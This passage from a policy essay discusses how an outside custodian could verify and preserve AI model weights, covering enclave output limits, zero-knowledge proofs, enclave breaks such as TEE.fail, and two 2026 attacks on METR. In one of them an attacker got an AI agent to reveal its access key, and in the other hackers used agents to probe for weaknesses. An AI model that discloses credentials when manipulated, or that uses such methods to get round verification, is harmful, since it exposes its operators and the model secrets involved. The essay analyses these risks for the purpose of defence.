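Limiting the size of an enclave's output protects model weights better than it protects training methods. If the enclave returns at most 1 kilobyte per query, investigators would need two billion queries to extract 2 terabytes of weights. But a valuable training method may fit into one sentence, and a single answer could reveal it, so people still have to review answers about training.

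Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for an enclave by letting a developer show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove a committed model produced a given output, and others that prove each training update used the committed data. The first kind could link an incident transcript to the sealed weights without exposing the weights.

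The difficulty with zero-knowledge proofs is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second for each training update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favors checking random samples on machines with no outside connection for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

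### Researchers have broken enclaves

Enclaves are not yet secure enough to protect a leading model from a government that controls the building where they run. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory, an attack called TEE.fail. With stolen keys, an attacker can also run AI work outside Nvidia's protection while making it appear protected. The Gemini trial relied on Intel's and Nvidia's enclaves.

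TEE.fail requires physical access, which a custodian always has but an outside hacker rarely does. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract a root secret from one generation of AMD processors. An enclave can still add useful protection at a site that both sides guard, with no network connection and tamper-evident seals. An enclave used alone in the developer's data centre would give a foreign investigator much less assurance.

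### A custodian becomes a target

An outside custodian attracts thieves because it holds sensitive material. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems in a security update on 31 August 2026. METR stores unpublished transcripts, access keys for unreleased models and confidential information from AI companies. The update does not mention model weights.

In March, one of METR's researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine. A flaw in an AI-written application switched off the login check without warning, and an attacker got an agent to reveal its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits on public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work uses so much computing and the key had no spending limit. The separation between staff limited the damage, because this researcher had no access to sensitive material.

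The May attack came closer to the kind of evidence a custodian would hold. Somebody warned METR that hackers, apparently after money and perhaps access to advanced models, were targeting it. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. At about the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could expose unpublished data, which mistakenly included some sensitive model outputs. The hackers tested the viewer in passing, but METR believes they did not find the bug, which an independent researcher later reported.

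METR had taken precautions. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information open only to small groups. After the attacks, it hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems and expanded its logging. It also deserves credit for publishing the mistakes. But sensitive data still ended up in the wrong database, even at a specialist organisation that AI companies trust with their secrets.

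The risk of theft is a strong objection to giving an outside body usable copies of model weights. Nobody can cancel a stolen model the way METR could cancel its stolen key. A central archive of models from several companies would also be worth more to a spy than any one company's servers.

The objection is weaker for fingerprints, which are useless to a thief, and for encrypted files whose key is stored elsewhere. A custodian can also reduce the risk by keeping those files offline and deleting them when the preservation period ends.
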